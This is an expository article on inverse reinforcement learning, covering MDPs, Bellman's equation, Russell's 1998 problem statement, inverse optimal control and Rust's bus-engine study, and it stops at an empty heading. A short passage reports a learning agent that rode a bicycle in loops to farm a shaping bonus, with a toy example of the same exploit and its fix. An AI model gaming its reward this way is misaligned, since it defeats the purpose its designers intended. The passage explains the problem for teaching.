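# Inferring Reward Functions from Observed Behavior: The 1998 Proposal

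## Rewards, policies and reinforcement learning

In a three-page conference abstract in July 1998, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that a learning agent could watch another agent and work out the reward that agent is optimizing, instead of copying its actions. Researchers now call this problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

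Inverse reinforcement learning is the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies the reward and the machine has to find the behavior.

### The model

Both problems use the same model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step an agent is in some *state*, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next, and it picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, perhaps unpredictably. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

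The *reward function* $R$ assigns each state, or each pair of state and action, a number that measures how good it is for the agent. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on both the state and the action. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let it depend on the state alone and remark that including the action adds no real difficulty. The state-only form, $R(s)$, keeps the formulas short.

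Rewards arrive over time, so the model also needs a way to weigh later rewards against immediate ones. It uses a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives on the next step and about 0.35 if it arrives ten steps from now. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest interpreting $\gamma$ as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite.

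A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. Each policy has a *value function*, the total discounted reward the agent can expect from a state onward if it follows that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \cdots \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

An *optimal policy* has the highest value from every starting state. In the discounted setting, there is always at least one that doesn't choose actions at random or change over time.

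Richard Bellman's equation from the 1950s ties all this together. In words, the value of a state under optimal behavior is the reward in that state plus the discounted value of wherever the best action leads, averaged over the possible outcomes. In symbols:

$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')$$

There is one such equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution, even though $V^*$ appears on both sides. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is because the right-hand side is a contraction. Applying it to two different guesses at the value function gives results that are at most $\gamma$ times as far apart as the guesses were. Repeating this step makes every starting guess converge to the same answer.

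The optimal policy follows directly from $V^*$. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value at the next state. The current state's reward, $R(s)$, cancels out of the comparison because the agent collects it whichever action it takes. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh uses this cancellation as the first step in working backward from a policy to a reward.

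### Two states, solved forward

An example world has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". "Stay" always leaves the agent where it is, and "move" always takes it to the other state. The reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, and the discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that stays in B forever collects 1 at every step, so B is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. An agent in A collects nothing now, but it can move and be in B on the next step, so A is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. To check that moving from A and staying in B really is optimal, compare each action with the alternative, assuming the agent behaves optimally afterward:

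| State | Worth of "stay" | Worth of "move" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| B | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |

"Move" is the better action in A and "stay" is the better action in B, so the values 9 for A and 10 for B satisfy Bellman's equation. The other policies do worse. An agent that always stays gets no reward if it starts in A. An agent that always moves alternates between the two states and collects a reward only every other step, which makes B worth about 5.3 and A about 4.7.

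With two states, one can guess the answer and check it. In larger problems, a computer can use *value iteration*, which starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of Bellman's equation. Starting from zero, the first sweep gives 0 for A and 1 for B, the second gives 0.9 and 1.9, and the third gives 1.71 and 2.71. It takes 44 sweeps to bring the value of B within 0.1 of its true value, but the policy is right after the first, because B has a higher value than A from then on. Kaelbling and colleagues note that in practice the policy is often right well before the values converge. This also suggests why it is hard to infer rewards from behavior, since many different sets of numbers lead to the same two choices.

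### Reinforcement learning in the late 1990s

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know them and has to learn by trial and error. After each action, it observes the next state and receives a numerical reward, but it isn't told which action would have been best.

One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the quantity in the table above for every pair of state and action. After each step, the agent moves the estimate for the action it just took slightly toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In the two-state world, the estimate for staying in B rises first because the reward is there. The estimate for moving from A to B rises later because it depends on B's estimated value. The estimates converge on the true values if the agent keeps trying every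 action in every state and shrinks its adjustments at a suitable rate.

By 1998 such methods had produced some striking results. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. Kaelbling and colleagues report that one version, after 1.5 million training games, lost to top professionals by a single point over 40 games. Crites and Barto trained a controller for four elevators serving ten floors. In simulation, its average squared waiting time was about 7% lower than that of the best rival algorithm and less than half that of the controller most common in real buildings. *Book reviews* (1999), which reviewed the field's new textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, opened with a similar list: chess, backgammon, elevators and the allocation of channels in cellular telephone systems.

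The survey concluded that many techniques worked on small problems but very few scaled to large ones. In every practical system it examined, people had to supply extra knowledge, either by splitting tasks into subtasks by hand or by reducing a robot's sensor readings to a few yes-or-no features.

Kaelbling and colleagues list imitation as one of several other sources of help. An agent could learn by watching another agent perform the task, though they thought real robots did not yet have the perception for it. A person could also drive the robot with a joystick or steering wheel. Imitation here is a way to reach a good policy sooner. The designer still specifies the reward, and none of the listed methods learns it.

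### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

Designing a reward function for a game is trivial. Rawat and Rust give the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The rules of chess already define the goal, so the designer only has to express it as numbers.

The elevator example is less clear-cut because someone had to choose to minimize *squared* waiting time. Squaring makes one two-minute wait as bad as four one-minute waits, and a different exponent would treat the passengers differently. The formula therefore includes a judgment about fairness, which is tolerable because there is only one quantity to consider.

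A reward function for driving has to put a numerical weight on each of many considerations. Abbeel and Ng list a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Although both could drive, neither believed he could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. The goal is easy enough to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but a program needs it as a function of the car's situation.

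Suppose the car loses 1 point for every second of travel and $C$ points for a collision, and that overtaking a certain truck saves 20 seconds but adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. The car should overtake if $C$ is below 20 million and stay behind the truck if $C$ is above it. The designer has to find a value for $C$, but few drivers could say whether their own is above or below 20 million, even though they make decisions like this on every trip. The designer must also assign points to passenger comfort, and each of these values affects every other decision the car makes.

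According to Abbeel and Ng, engineers in practice adjust the reward by hand until the behavior looks right. They call the difficulty of specifying rewards "a significant barrier" to wider use of reinforcement learning, based on their own work with several robots and conversations with engineers in industry rather than measurements. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* similarly reports that good paths for a robotic car usually depend on careful hand-engineering of the trade-offs in its cost function (a reward with the sign reversed), and that demonstrating a few good trajectories is often much easier.

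Adjusting the reward by hand can also go wrong, because the agent optimizes the reward as written. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal. They had added a bonus to speed up learning, and the agent began riding in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

The same fault can occur in the two-state world. Suppose a designer worries that the agent will be slow to discover B and gives it a bonus of 2 each time it moves from A to B. Staying in B is still worth 10, but repeatedly leaving and returning for the bonus is now worth about 14.7. The optimal policy is therefore to move back and forth forever, and any bonus above 1 has this effect.

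Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that do not come from a *potential*. A potential assigns a number to each state, and the bonus for a step is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. With such a bonus, the agent loses on the trip from B back to A what it gained on the trip out, so repeating the loop earns it no extra reward.

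None of this makes specifying a reward worse than writing the policy directly. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three ways to automate a task. The most direct is to specify the steps, but it is often easier to specify a reward and let reinforcement learning find them. When the reward is also too hard to specify, one can try to learn it from demonstrations. They think this suits tasks such as walking and driving, which people do easily but struggle to describe. Even a robot inserting a peg using only camera images needs a reward function that is far from trivial.

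In Abbeel and Ng's version of learning a reward function from demonstrations, a designer still has to list the features that might matter, such as collisions and lane position. The algorithm then uses the demonstrations to set the weights on those features.

### From reward to behavior, and from behavior to reward

The forward problem is to find a policy given a complete MDP, including its reward function. In the inverse problem, observed behavior is given instead of the reward function. Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R for an MDP without a reward function. The data may be the observed agent's whole policy or, more realistically, a set of trajectories, which record the states it passed through and usually the actions it took. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the task as a search for the reward parameters that best explain the expert's behavior.

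Reversing the question makes it harder in two ways, the first of which is computational. Testing a candidate reward generally requires solving the forward problem to find out what an agent with that reward would do. Rawat and Rust point out that inference therefore requires solving the MDP repeatedly, and even one solution can take a lot of computation. One sweep of value iteration takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states.

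The other difficulty, which would remain even with unlimited computing power, is that many rewards fit the same behavior in the inverse direction, whereas the optimal values in the forward direction are unique. Someone who watches the agent leave A and remain in B can tell that B is better, but a reward of 5 in B would have led to the same two choices as a reward of 1.

The observer also has to know or assume how the agent weighs the future. Kaelbling and colleagues construct a small environment in which the agent first chooses among three actions. At a discount factor of 0.9, the actions are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the agent should take the second. At 0.2, it should take the first. The rewards are the same in both cases, but an observer who had the wrong discount factor would try to explain the different choice by different rewards.

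## What Russell asked in 1998

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) lists what an observer needs to know, besides what the agent did, to infer the agent's reward. The abstract is on pages 101 to 103 of the proceedings of that year's Conference on Computational Learning Theory, published on 24 July. The conference was mostly about mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms. The title refers to a different problem, which Russell had been working on for several years: how an agent can learn and act when it can't see everything that matters.

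### The research program around the question

In *Uncertain Learning Agents*, an invited talk from the previous year, Russell argued that AI had only recently begun to take *partial observability* seriously. An environment is partially observable when the agent can sense only part of its state, as when a parked van hides a cyclist from a driver. Russell suggested that partial observability is perhaps the main reason agents need memory and internal representations. An agent that could see the whole state of an MDP could choose its action from the current state alone.

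Russell was working on methods for learning a model of such an environment, using the model to track what is happening, and doing reinforcement learning with hierarchical descriptions of behavior.

Keeping track means updating probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose the agent in the two-state world can't see which state it is in, but has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If it starts out thinking A and B equally likely and the sensor reports B, it should now think B 80% likely. If it stays where it is and the sensor reports B again, the probability rises to about 94% (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04)). These probabilities make up the agent's *belief state*, and the agent has to base its actions on them because it doesn't know the true state.

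With two states this is easy, but an environment described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states. A *probabilistic network* avoids listing them all by recording which facts depend directly on which others, and a dynamic network repeats this structure at each time step. Of the abstract's 23 references, six are about probabilistic networks or updating beliefs in complex processes, and three more are about acting under partial observability. Russell co-wrote four of the six.

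The list also includes a paper by Parr and Russell on reinforcement learning with hierarchies of machines. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a Mindscape podcast interview recorded during the COVID-19 lockdowns, Russell explained why hierarchy matters. AlphaGo, which beat the human world champion at Go, can look about 50 moves ahead. If each move were a command to a muscle, 50 moves would cover about a tenth of a second. Doing a PhD takes about a trillion such commands, so a person has to plan it in much larger units.

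Nine of the 23 references fit this program less well. Six concern animal behavior, such as foraging in bees and song learning in birds, and three come from economics and decision analysis. These fields study agents whose rewards nobody has specified.

The animal studies fit a later story about how the question occurred to Russell. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem*, Russell was struck in the 1990s by how similarly people walk across cultures and periods. He suspected that some kind of physical optimization, not just imitation, explained this, but he didn't know exactly what people were optimizing. The guide summarizes a secondhand account, so the details may be off. Still, two of the 1998 references are about how horses change gait, and one of those is about the energy each gait uses.

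### The problem statement

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restated Russell's definition. The observer has:

- a record of how the agent behaves over time, in varied circumstances
- a record of the agent's sensory inputs
- a model of the environment

From these, the observer has to determine the reward function the agent is optimizing. Ramachandran and Amir shorten the last item in the list. Others repeat the fuller wording, which refers to the physical environment, including the agent's body.

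The list doesn't include the discount factor, although the observer needs that too.

### Why one circumstance is not enough

Suppose a cow walks five minutes every afternoon to a pond under some trees. It may want the water or the shade. Let $w$ be the value of the water to the cow, $h$ the value of the shade and $c$ the cost of a minute's walk. If the alternative is to stay put and get nothing, the walk tells the observer only that

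$$w + h > 5c$$

The cow could be indifferent to water, or to shade, and still make the same walk. Watching it repeat that walk for another hundred afternoons wouldn't reveal whether it wants water, shade, or both.

Now suppose the farmer drains the pond and puts a trough ten minutes away in one direction, while the nearest trees are four minutes away in the other. The cow has time for only one and goes to the trough, so $w - 10c > h - 4c$. The cow therefore values water more than shade, by over six minutes of walking. If the farmer moves the trough 25 minutes away and the cow now chooses the trees, the difference must be less than 21 minutes. Each new circumstance adds an inequality and rules out some of the remaining possible rewards.

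The record also has to extend over time because many actions are rewarded only later. The cow's first few steps toward the trough may also be steps toward the gate. In the two-state world, an agent that moves from A gets no reward in A, so to understand the move, the observer has to see where the agent ends up and what it does there.

When Ramachandran and Amir translate the definition into MDP terms, the record of behavior becomes the agent's policy. A policy covers every state of a single environment. If the trough's position isn't part of the state, the policy doesn't specify what the cow would do if the farmer moved the trough.

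### What the agent can sense

A mouse runs past a piece of cheese without stopping. If the cheese is in plain view, the mouse probably isn't hungry or doesn't like cheese. But if an opaque cover hides the cheese and traps its smell, the mouse's behavior isn't evidence of its taste in food. An observer who knows where the cheese is, but not what the mouse can see and smell, would wrongly conclude that the mouse is indifferent to cheese.

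The agent with the unreliable sensor can be even more misleading. Suppose it is in B, where the reward is, but thinks A and B equally likely, and the sensor wrongly reports A. It now thinks there is an 80% chance that it is in A, so it sensibly moves. An observer who sees only the true state would see the agent leave the reward, but one who also has the sensor's readings could tell that it was trying to get to B.

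Even with a record of an agent's sensory inputs, the observer can infer its beliefs only by assuming something about what it believed beforehand and how it updates. An agent that wrongly thinks its sensor is right 99% of the time will act differently on the same readings from one that knows the sensor's true accuracy. Owain Evans, who works on models of agents, and a co-author therefore describe the task as inferring both the preferences and the beliefs behind an agent's actions. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) attempts this with a method that assumes the agent knows the basic structure of its task but not the exact parameters, and infers what the agent believes about them. The test case was a simulated agent in a neuroscience task that involves catching fireflies in virtual reality.

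Most later work leaves this problem out. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the MDP by far the most popular model of the observed agent, and their formal definition assumes that the observer sees every state and action perfectly. In an MDP the agent also sees the full state, so the record of states is also a record of the agent's sensory inputs. This simplifies the mathematics a great deal, but it removes partial observability, which was the main subject of Russell's research program. Some methods keep it by modeling the agent with a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent gets only incomplete or noisy observations of the state.

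### What the agent's body can do

Suppose a horse stands by a fence with better grass on the other side. The better grass is worth 4 to the horse and a fall costs it 10. A sound horse clears the fence 95% of the time, so jumping is worth $0.95 \times 4 - 0.05 \times 10 = 3.3$ on average, and it should jump. A lame horse clears the fence only half the time, so jumping is worth $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 10 = -3$ on average, and it should stay where it is.

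The two horses have the same reward function, but an observer who doesn't know about the bad leg will infer different ones. If the observer assumes that the lame horse would clear the fence 95% of the time, its refusal to jump makes sense only if the better grass is worth less than about 0.53, so the horse looks lazy or uninterested in the grass.

The body belongs in the environment model because the result of a jump depends on the horse's legs as much as on the height of the fence. The observer also has to learn about the body from something besides the horse's jumping behavior, such as a veterinary examination, because a sound horse that hates jumping and a lame horse that doesn't mind it may both stay on their side of the fence all day.

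### The assumption that the agent is optimizing

Russell defined the problem as finding *the* reward function that the agent is optimizing, which presupposes that there is one and that the observer can identify it. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which the observer can't. An agent keeps returning to a state where its action has a 40% chance of leaving it there and a 30% chance of taking it to each of two other states. The agent may value that state, or it may value either of the other two and return for another chance of reaching it. Ramachandran and Amir conclude that the answer should be a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single one.

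In Russell's view, the assumption that an agent optimizes something doesn't require the agent to calculate, only to act *as if* it were maximizing something. In the Mindscape interview, he gives the example of an eyelid that closes when a finger comes toward the eye. The brain doesn't calculate the expected harm from an eye injury, but the reflex matches the result of such a calculation.

The assumption rules out almost nothing when taken this loosely. For any fixed policy, an observer can invent a reward function that gives 1 when the agent follows the policy and 0 otherwise, which makes the policy optimal. For example, an agent that stays in A forever while the reward is in B would be optimal under a reward function that rewards staying in A.

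The assumption that an agent is optimizing a reward function rules out more behavior if the same function has to explain the agent's choices in different circumstances. Russell's example is someone who would pay to swap a plain pizza for a sausage one, sausage for pineapple, and pineapple for plain again. Each choice makes sense by itself, but no assignment of one number to each pizza explains all three. This is another reason to observe an agent in varied circumstances, since the observer can then find out that it is not optimizing any reward of the kind under consideration.

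Ramachandran and Amir assume that the observed agent is trying to maximize its total reward and that its policy stays the same over time. The first assumption excludes an agent that sometimes takes random actions to explore its environment. These assumptions suit a trained expert better than some of the animals in the work Russell cites. A young songbird still learning its song makes many sounds that it will later drop, and an observer who took each of them as optimal would infer the wrong reward.

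Russell says in the interview that humans "don't behave rationally", because finding the best action in a realistic situation would take far more computation than any brain or machine can do. The 1998 definition works only if people's behavior is close enough to optimal to reveal what they want.

### Copying an action and inferring its purpose

A learner can also use the same observations without inferring rewards. In *behavioral cloning*, the learner records which action the observed agent takes in each state and trains a policy to do the same. The learner doesn't need a model of the environment or have to assume that the agent acts optimally. A good copy of the agent's behavior may be enough if the learner will face the same situations.

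The difference between copying behavior and inferring a reward appears when the environment changes. An observer of the two-state world sees the agent press "move" in A and "stay" in B. Suppose someone then swaps the wiring, so that "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" leaves it where it is. The table compares a learner that copied the presses with one that inferred the reward and knows about the new wiring.

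| Learner | In A | In B | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the actions | presses "move", remains in A | presses "stay", goes to A | 0 | 1 |
| Inferred the reward | presses "stay", goes to B | presses "move", remains in B | 9 | 10 |

The copying learner gets stuck in A because it learned which buttons to press but not what they were for. The other learner solves the forward problem again with the same reward and gets the full value, but only if it knows about the new wiring. With the old environment model, it would press the same buttons as the copying learner and do just as badly.

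Inferring the reward is also riskier than copying in one respect. If the observer wrongly infers that the agent was trying to leave A, rather than to be in B, the inferred reward may lead to quite different behavior in a new environment. A learner that only copies can't make this mistake because it doesn't infer a purpose.

People don't always choose the more efficient option. According to SuperSummary, Christian describes experiments in which children copied every step of a task, even steps they could tell were unnecessary, while chimpanzees tended to skip the irrelevant ones. One interpretation is that the children were inferring what the demonstrator intended as they copied.

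### Three reasons for wanting the answer

The literature gives three main reasons for inferring rewards. The first is to explain the behavior of animals and people, whose reward functions are unknown. The second is that a reward function may describe a task more briefly than a policy and carry over better to new situations. The third is *apprenticeship learning*, in which a machine learns to perform a task from an expert's demonstrations.

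Arora and Doshi credit Russell's 1998 abstract with the idea of modeling animals and people because such models are hard to specify by hand, and with the point that a reward function transfers better than a policy. They don't credit Russell with the point that a reward function describes a task succinctly, although by 2007 Ramachandran and Amir were calling it the most succinct description of a task.

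Apprenticeship learning, as a motive for inferring reward functions, is harder to trace to 1998. Ng and Russell name it two years later in the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, together with finding the reward function that a "natural system" is optimizing. Some later summaries attribute this motive to the 1998 abstract too, but none of the titles in that abstract's reference list is about teaching a robot by demonstration, even though Atkeson and Schaal had published work on that in 1997.

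## The same question earlier in control theory and economics

Control engineers were working on a version of Russell's question by 1964, and economists by the late 1970s. Engineers call a policy a *control law* and the machine or process it controls the *plant*. Instead of a reward function, they use a *performance index*, which adds up costs over time, so the best control law minimizes the index.

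### Kalman's inverse problem

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. Control theorists call this *inverse optimal control*. Russell's 1998 definition, by contrast, requires finding a single reward function.

The problem is trivial without restrictions. As Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, point out, any control system is optimal under some loss function, even an unstable system whose errors keep growing. Kalman therefore assumed that:

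- the plant is linear and constant, so its rate of change is a fixed weighted sum of its present state and the control
- the control law is linear and constant too, so the control is a fixed weighted sum of the state variables
- the controller can measure every state variable
- the performance index is quadratic, which means that it charges for squares and products of the variables, with constant weights
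- there is only one control variable

Under these assumptions, he proved that a stable control law is optimal if and only if its *return difference* has an absolute value of at least 1 at every frequency. To find the return difference, an engineer cuts the feedback loop, sends an oscillating signal in at the cut, and subtracts the signal that comes back from the one sent in. If the result is larger than the original signal, feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components. Engineers had traditionally used feedback for this purpose, so the theorem connected their practice to the newer theory of optimal control. It also lets an observer check whether a control law is optimal for some index of this kind before looking for that index.

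Kalman started from a formula for the control law rather than from observations of an agent. He hoped that studying the inverse problem would reveal properties that all optimal control laws share.

### What a human operator optimizes

A year later, Obermayer and Muckler of the Bunker-Ramo Corporation in California applied Kalman's idea to people in a study for NASA. By then engineers could compute the best control law for a given performance index, but they had no good way to choose the index. Obermayer and Muckler quote two designers of aerospace control systems who tried one index after another until they judged the result good. Four decades later, Abbeel and Ng described engineers tuning reward functions in much the same way.

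The operators were doing *tracking* tasks, which meant watching an error on a display and moving a control to bring it back to zero. Engineers widely believed that trained operators were optimizing something, but couldn't say what. Earlier studies had guessed a criterion and tested it. In 1960, Leonard took equations that others had fitted to operators' responses and varied the coefficients to see whether other values would have given a smaller mean squared error. He concluded that trained people often come close to the minimum, within human limits. The exception was the control of an F-80 jet's ailerons, which the subject had handled loosely while concentrating on pitch. Obermayer and Muckler wanted to calculate the criterion from the operator's behavior instead of guessing it.

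Their simplest example has a single state variable $x$, which the operator tries to hold at zero. Without any control, $x$ decays at a rate $a$. The operator applies a control $u$ in proportion to $x$, with a gain $K$:

$$x' = -ax + u, \qquad u = -Kx$$

In this example, the display and the stick add no dynamics, so the decay rate comes from the lag in the operator's response. Obermayer and Muckler moved that lag into the plant, in effect treating the operator's body as part of the environment, as Russell's definition later did.

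Suppose the operator is minimizing

$$J = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^\infty \left(Qx^2 + u^2\right) dt$$

Here $Q$ is the weight on error. The weight on control can be set to 1 because only the ratio matters. Doubling both weights would double every cost and leave the best control unchanged.

To find $Q$, write the lowest possible cost from a starting point $x$ as $\frac{1}{2}Px^2$, where $P$ is an unknown constant. Bellman's equation in continuous time requires that, under the best control, the cost the operator is incurring now exactly offsets the fall in the cost still to come:

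$$0 = \min_u \left[\tfrac{1}{2}Qx^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 + Px(-ax + u)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is smallest when $u = -Px$. The operator uses $u = -Kx$, so if the operator is optimizing, $P = K$. Substituting this gives a simple case of what control theorists call the *Riccati equation*:

$$0 = K^2 + 2aK - Q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = K(K + 2a)$$

With $K = 2$ and $a = 1$, $Q = 8$, so the operator behaves as if squared error mattered eight times as much as squared control. Solving the forward problem from $x = 1$ with $Q = 8$ confirms this. The total cost is 1.125 with a gain of 1 and about 1.06 with a gain of 3, and it reaches its minimum of 1 with a gain of 2.

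Kalman's test gives the same answer. For this system, the squared return difference at frequency $\omega$ is

$$\frac{\omega^2 + (a + K)^2}{\omega^2 + a^2}$$

This is at least 1 exactly when $K(K + 2a)$, which is $Q$, is not negative. Suppose $a = 1$ and the operator uses a gain of −0.5, pushing $x$ away from zero. The system is still stable because $x$ decays faster than the operator pushes it. But $Q$ is −0.75, so this control law would make sense only for someone who wanted error.

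An operator's goal may also stay the same when the behavior changes. If $Q$ is 8 and the plant has no decay of its own, the best gain is about 2.83 instead of 2. Someone who compared only the gains would see two different habits, even though inferring the weights would show the same goal. Obermayer and Muckler made this argument in 1965, when they suggested that operators, who were known to respond differently to different plants, may be optimizing on the same basis throughout.

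### Negative weights

The evidence for a constant goal was weak. Obermayer and Muckler applied their method to linear equations that earlier experimenters had fitted to people's responses. They dropped the term for the operator's reaction time because the method couldn't handle it. Most conditions had only one subject, and Obermayer and Muckler called the investigation "quite exploratory".

For 13 conditions, the fitted equations had a single state variable, as in the example. $Q$ was positive in all 13 but ranged from about 7 to 507, so if the model is right, the operators weren't all minimizing the same index. Obermayer and Muckler were more encouraged by Elkind and Forgie's earlier finding that the product of an operator's gain and bandwidth, which is $K$, stayed roughly constant across various inputs. When $K$ is much larger than $2a$, $Q$ is close to $K^2$, so a constant $K$ would imply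 a constant $Q$. In several of the 13 conditions, though, $K$ was smaller than $2a$.

The method needed more assumptions with two or three state variables. With three, a quadratic index has six separate weights on the state, but the operator's behavior provides only three equations, so Obermayer and Muckler set the weights on all cross-products to zero.

Some of the remaining weights were negative. Taken literally, a negative weight means that the operator wanted more error. In one set of experiments, by Adams, the weight on the third state variable was negative in all eight conditions. But each of these weights equals minus twice one of the coefficients in the fitted equation, and that coefficient was always positive. The negative sign came from the form of the equation, so it would have appeared for any operator.

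Obermayer and Muckler gave two possible explanations. Kalman's result requires a control law that responds to every state variable, and the equations that produced negative weights left some out. Operators may have estimated the missing variables from what they could see. An automatic controller would use a filter for this, and the fitted equation would include the filter's dynamics as part of the operator's response, which the method did not account for.

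The other explanation is that the operators did respond to the missing variables, such as higher derivatives of the error, but the measurements weren't precise enough to show it. Obermayer and Muckler took one of the fitted equations and found that adding a moderate response to one more variable was enough to make the operator optimal in Kalman's sense. This shows only that a small measurement error could have produced the negative weights. They also noted that an operator who was minimizing the absolute error instead of its square might not appear to be optimizing at all.

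Experimenters had not told their subjects exactly what to optimize. The usual instructions implied keeping the error small but gave no relative weights for error, its rate of change and effort. Obermayer and Muckler warned that until experimenters fixed this, they would be collecting data from "various different subjects doing various different tasks at their own whimsy".

### Structural estimation in economics

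Economists had a different reason for inferring preferences. They wanted to predict what people would do under policies that nobody had tried.

Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of what would happen under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' decisions to buy, keep and sell cars to estimate their preferences, and then calculated how they would respond to other taxes. They found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on gasoline could make most citizens better off, increase revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

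This approach is called *structural estimation*. The alternative, *reduced-form* estimation, summarizes how people behave without inferring why. The difference is similar to that between reward inference and behavioral cloning, and structural estimation shares reward inference's advantage when the environment changes.

Sargent (1978), in *Estimation of Dynamic Labor Demand Schedules Under Rational Expectations*, applied the idea to employers. When hiring and firing are expensive, a firm has to look ahead, and it may keep workers through a bad month if it expects a good year. How many people it employs therefore depends on both what it wants and what it expects, and an economist who sees only employment and wages has to separate the two.

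Sargent assumed *rational expectations*, which means that firms' beliefs about the future match the actual probabilities. This and his assumptions about how technology changes over time restrict how employment, overtime and the real wage can depend on their own and one another's past values. He had more restrictions than he needed to estimate the model, so he could use the extra ones to test it. In Russell's terms, rational expectations supply the model of the environment. Without them, the economist would have to infer the firm's beliefs as well as its goals.

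### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each bus's engine with a rebuilt one. Replacing an engine cost thousands of dollars, but an old engine was more likely to break down on the road.

Rust described this as an "inverse" problem 11 years before Russell's abstract. Operations researchers had long worked out the best replacement strategy for a given objective, whereas Rust started with the decisions and inferred the objective. Zurcher was a good subject because he had over 20 years of experience and, if he valued his job, a reason to make good decisions.

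Zurcher provided monthly odometer readings and maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated the model on 104 of them. Its main parts are:

- **State:** the number of miles since the bus last got a new engine, in steps of 5,000.
- **Choice:** keep the engine for another month or replace it, which resets the mileage to zero.
- **Costs:** a monthly operating cost $c(x)$ that depends on the mileage $x$, and a replacement cost $RC$.

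The operating cost includes fuel, insurance, maintenance and the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. Ledgers don't record lost goodwill, so Rust had to infer how much Zurcher thought it was worth.

In the simplest version of this model, the best policy is to replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher replaced one at 82,400 miles and another at 387,300. Rust explained the differences by assuming that Zurcher knew things the records didn't show. For example, a driver might have reported that a bus was running smoothly, or all the service bays might have been full. Treating the differences as random mistakes would have contradicted Rust's assumption that Zurcher was optimizing.

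Rust represented this private information as a random amount added to the value of each choice every month. Leaving it aside, the two choices are worth

$$v_{\text{keep}}(x) = -c(x) + \gamma\, E[V \mid x, \text{keep}]$$

$$v_{\text{replace}}(x) = -RC - c(0) + \gamma\, E[V \mid x, \text{replace}]$$

where $V$ is the value of the bus's situation next month. If the random amounts follow a particular bell-like distribution, the *extreme value* distribution, the probability that Zurcher replaces the engine has a simple formula:

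$$P(\text{replace} \mid x) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{replace}}(x)}}{e^{v_{\text{keep}}(x)} + e^{v_{\text{replace}}(x)}}$$

When keeping the engine and replacing it are worth the same, the probability of replacement is 50%. When keeping it is worth 5 units more, the probability falls to about 0.7%. Zurcher replaced engines at a similar rate, 60 times in 8,156 monthly observations.

The *likelihood* of a set of costs is the probability of everything in the records under the model with those costs. Rust calculated it by multiplying together, for every bus and every month, the probability of Zurcher's decision and the probability of the distance the bus had traveled. He then searched for the costs with the highest likelihood. For each set of costs he tried, his program had to solve Bellman's equation again to find the values of the two choices. Evaluating one set with 16,000 observations took about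 four minutes on an IBM PC.

For this calculation to be practical, Rust had to assume that the private information doesn't persist from month to month except through mileage. He admitted this was a strong assumption. If Zurcher knows that an engine is bad this month, he will usually still know it next month.

### What the decisions revealed

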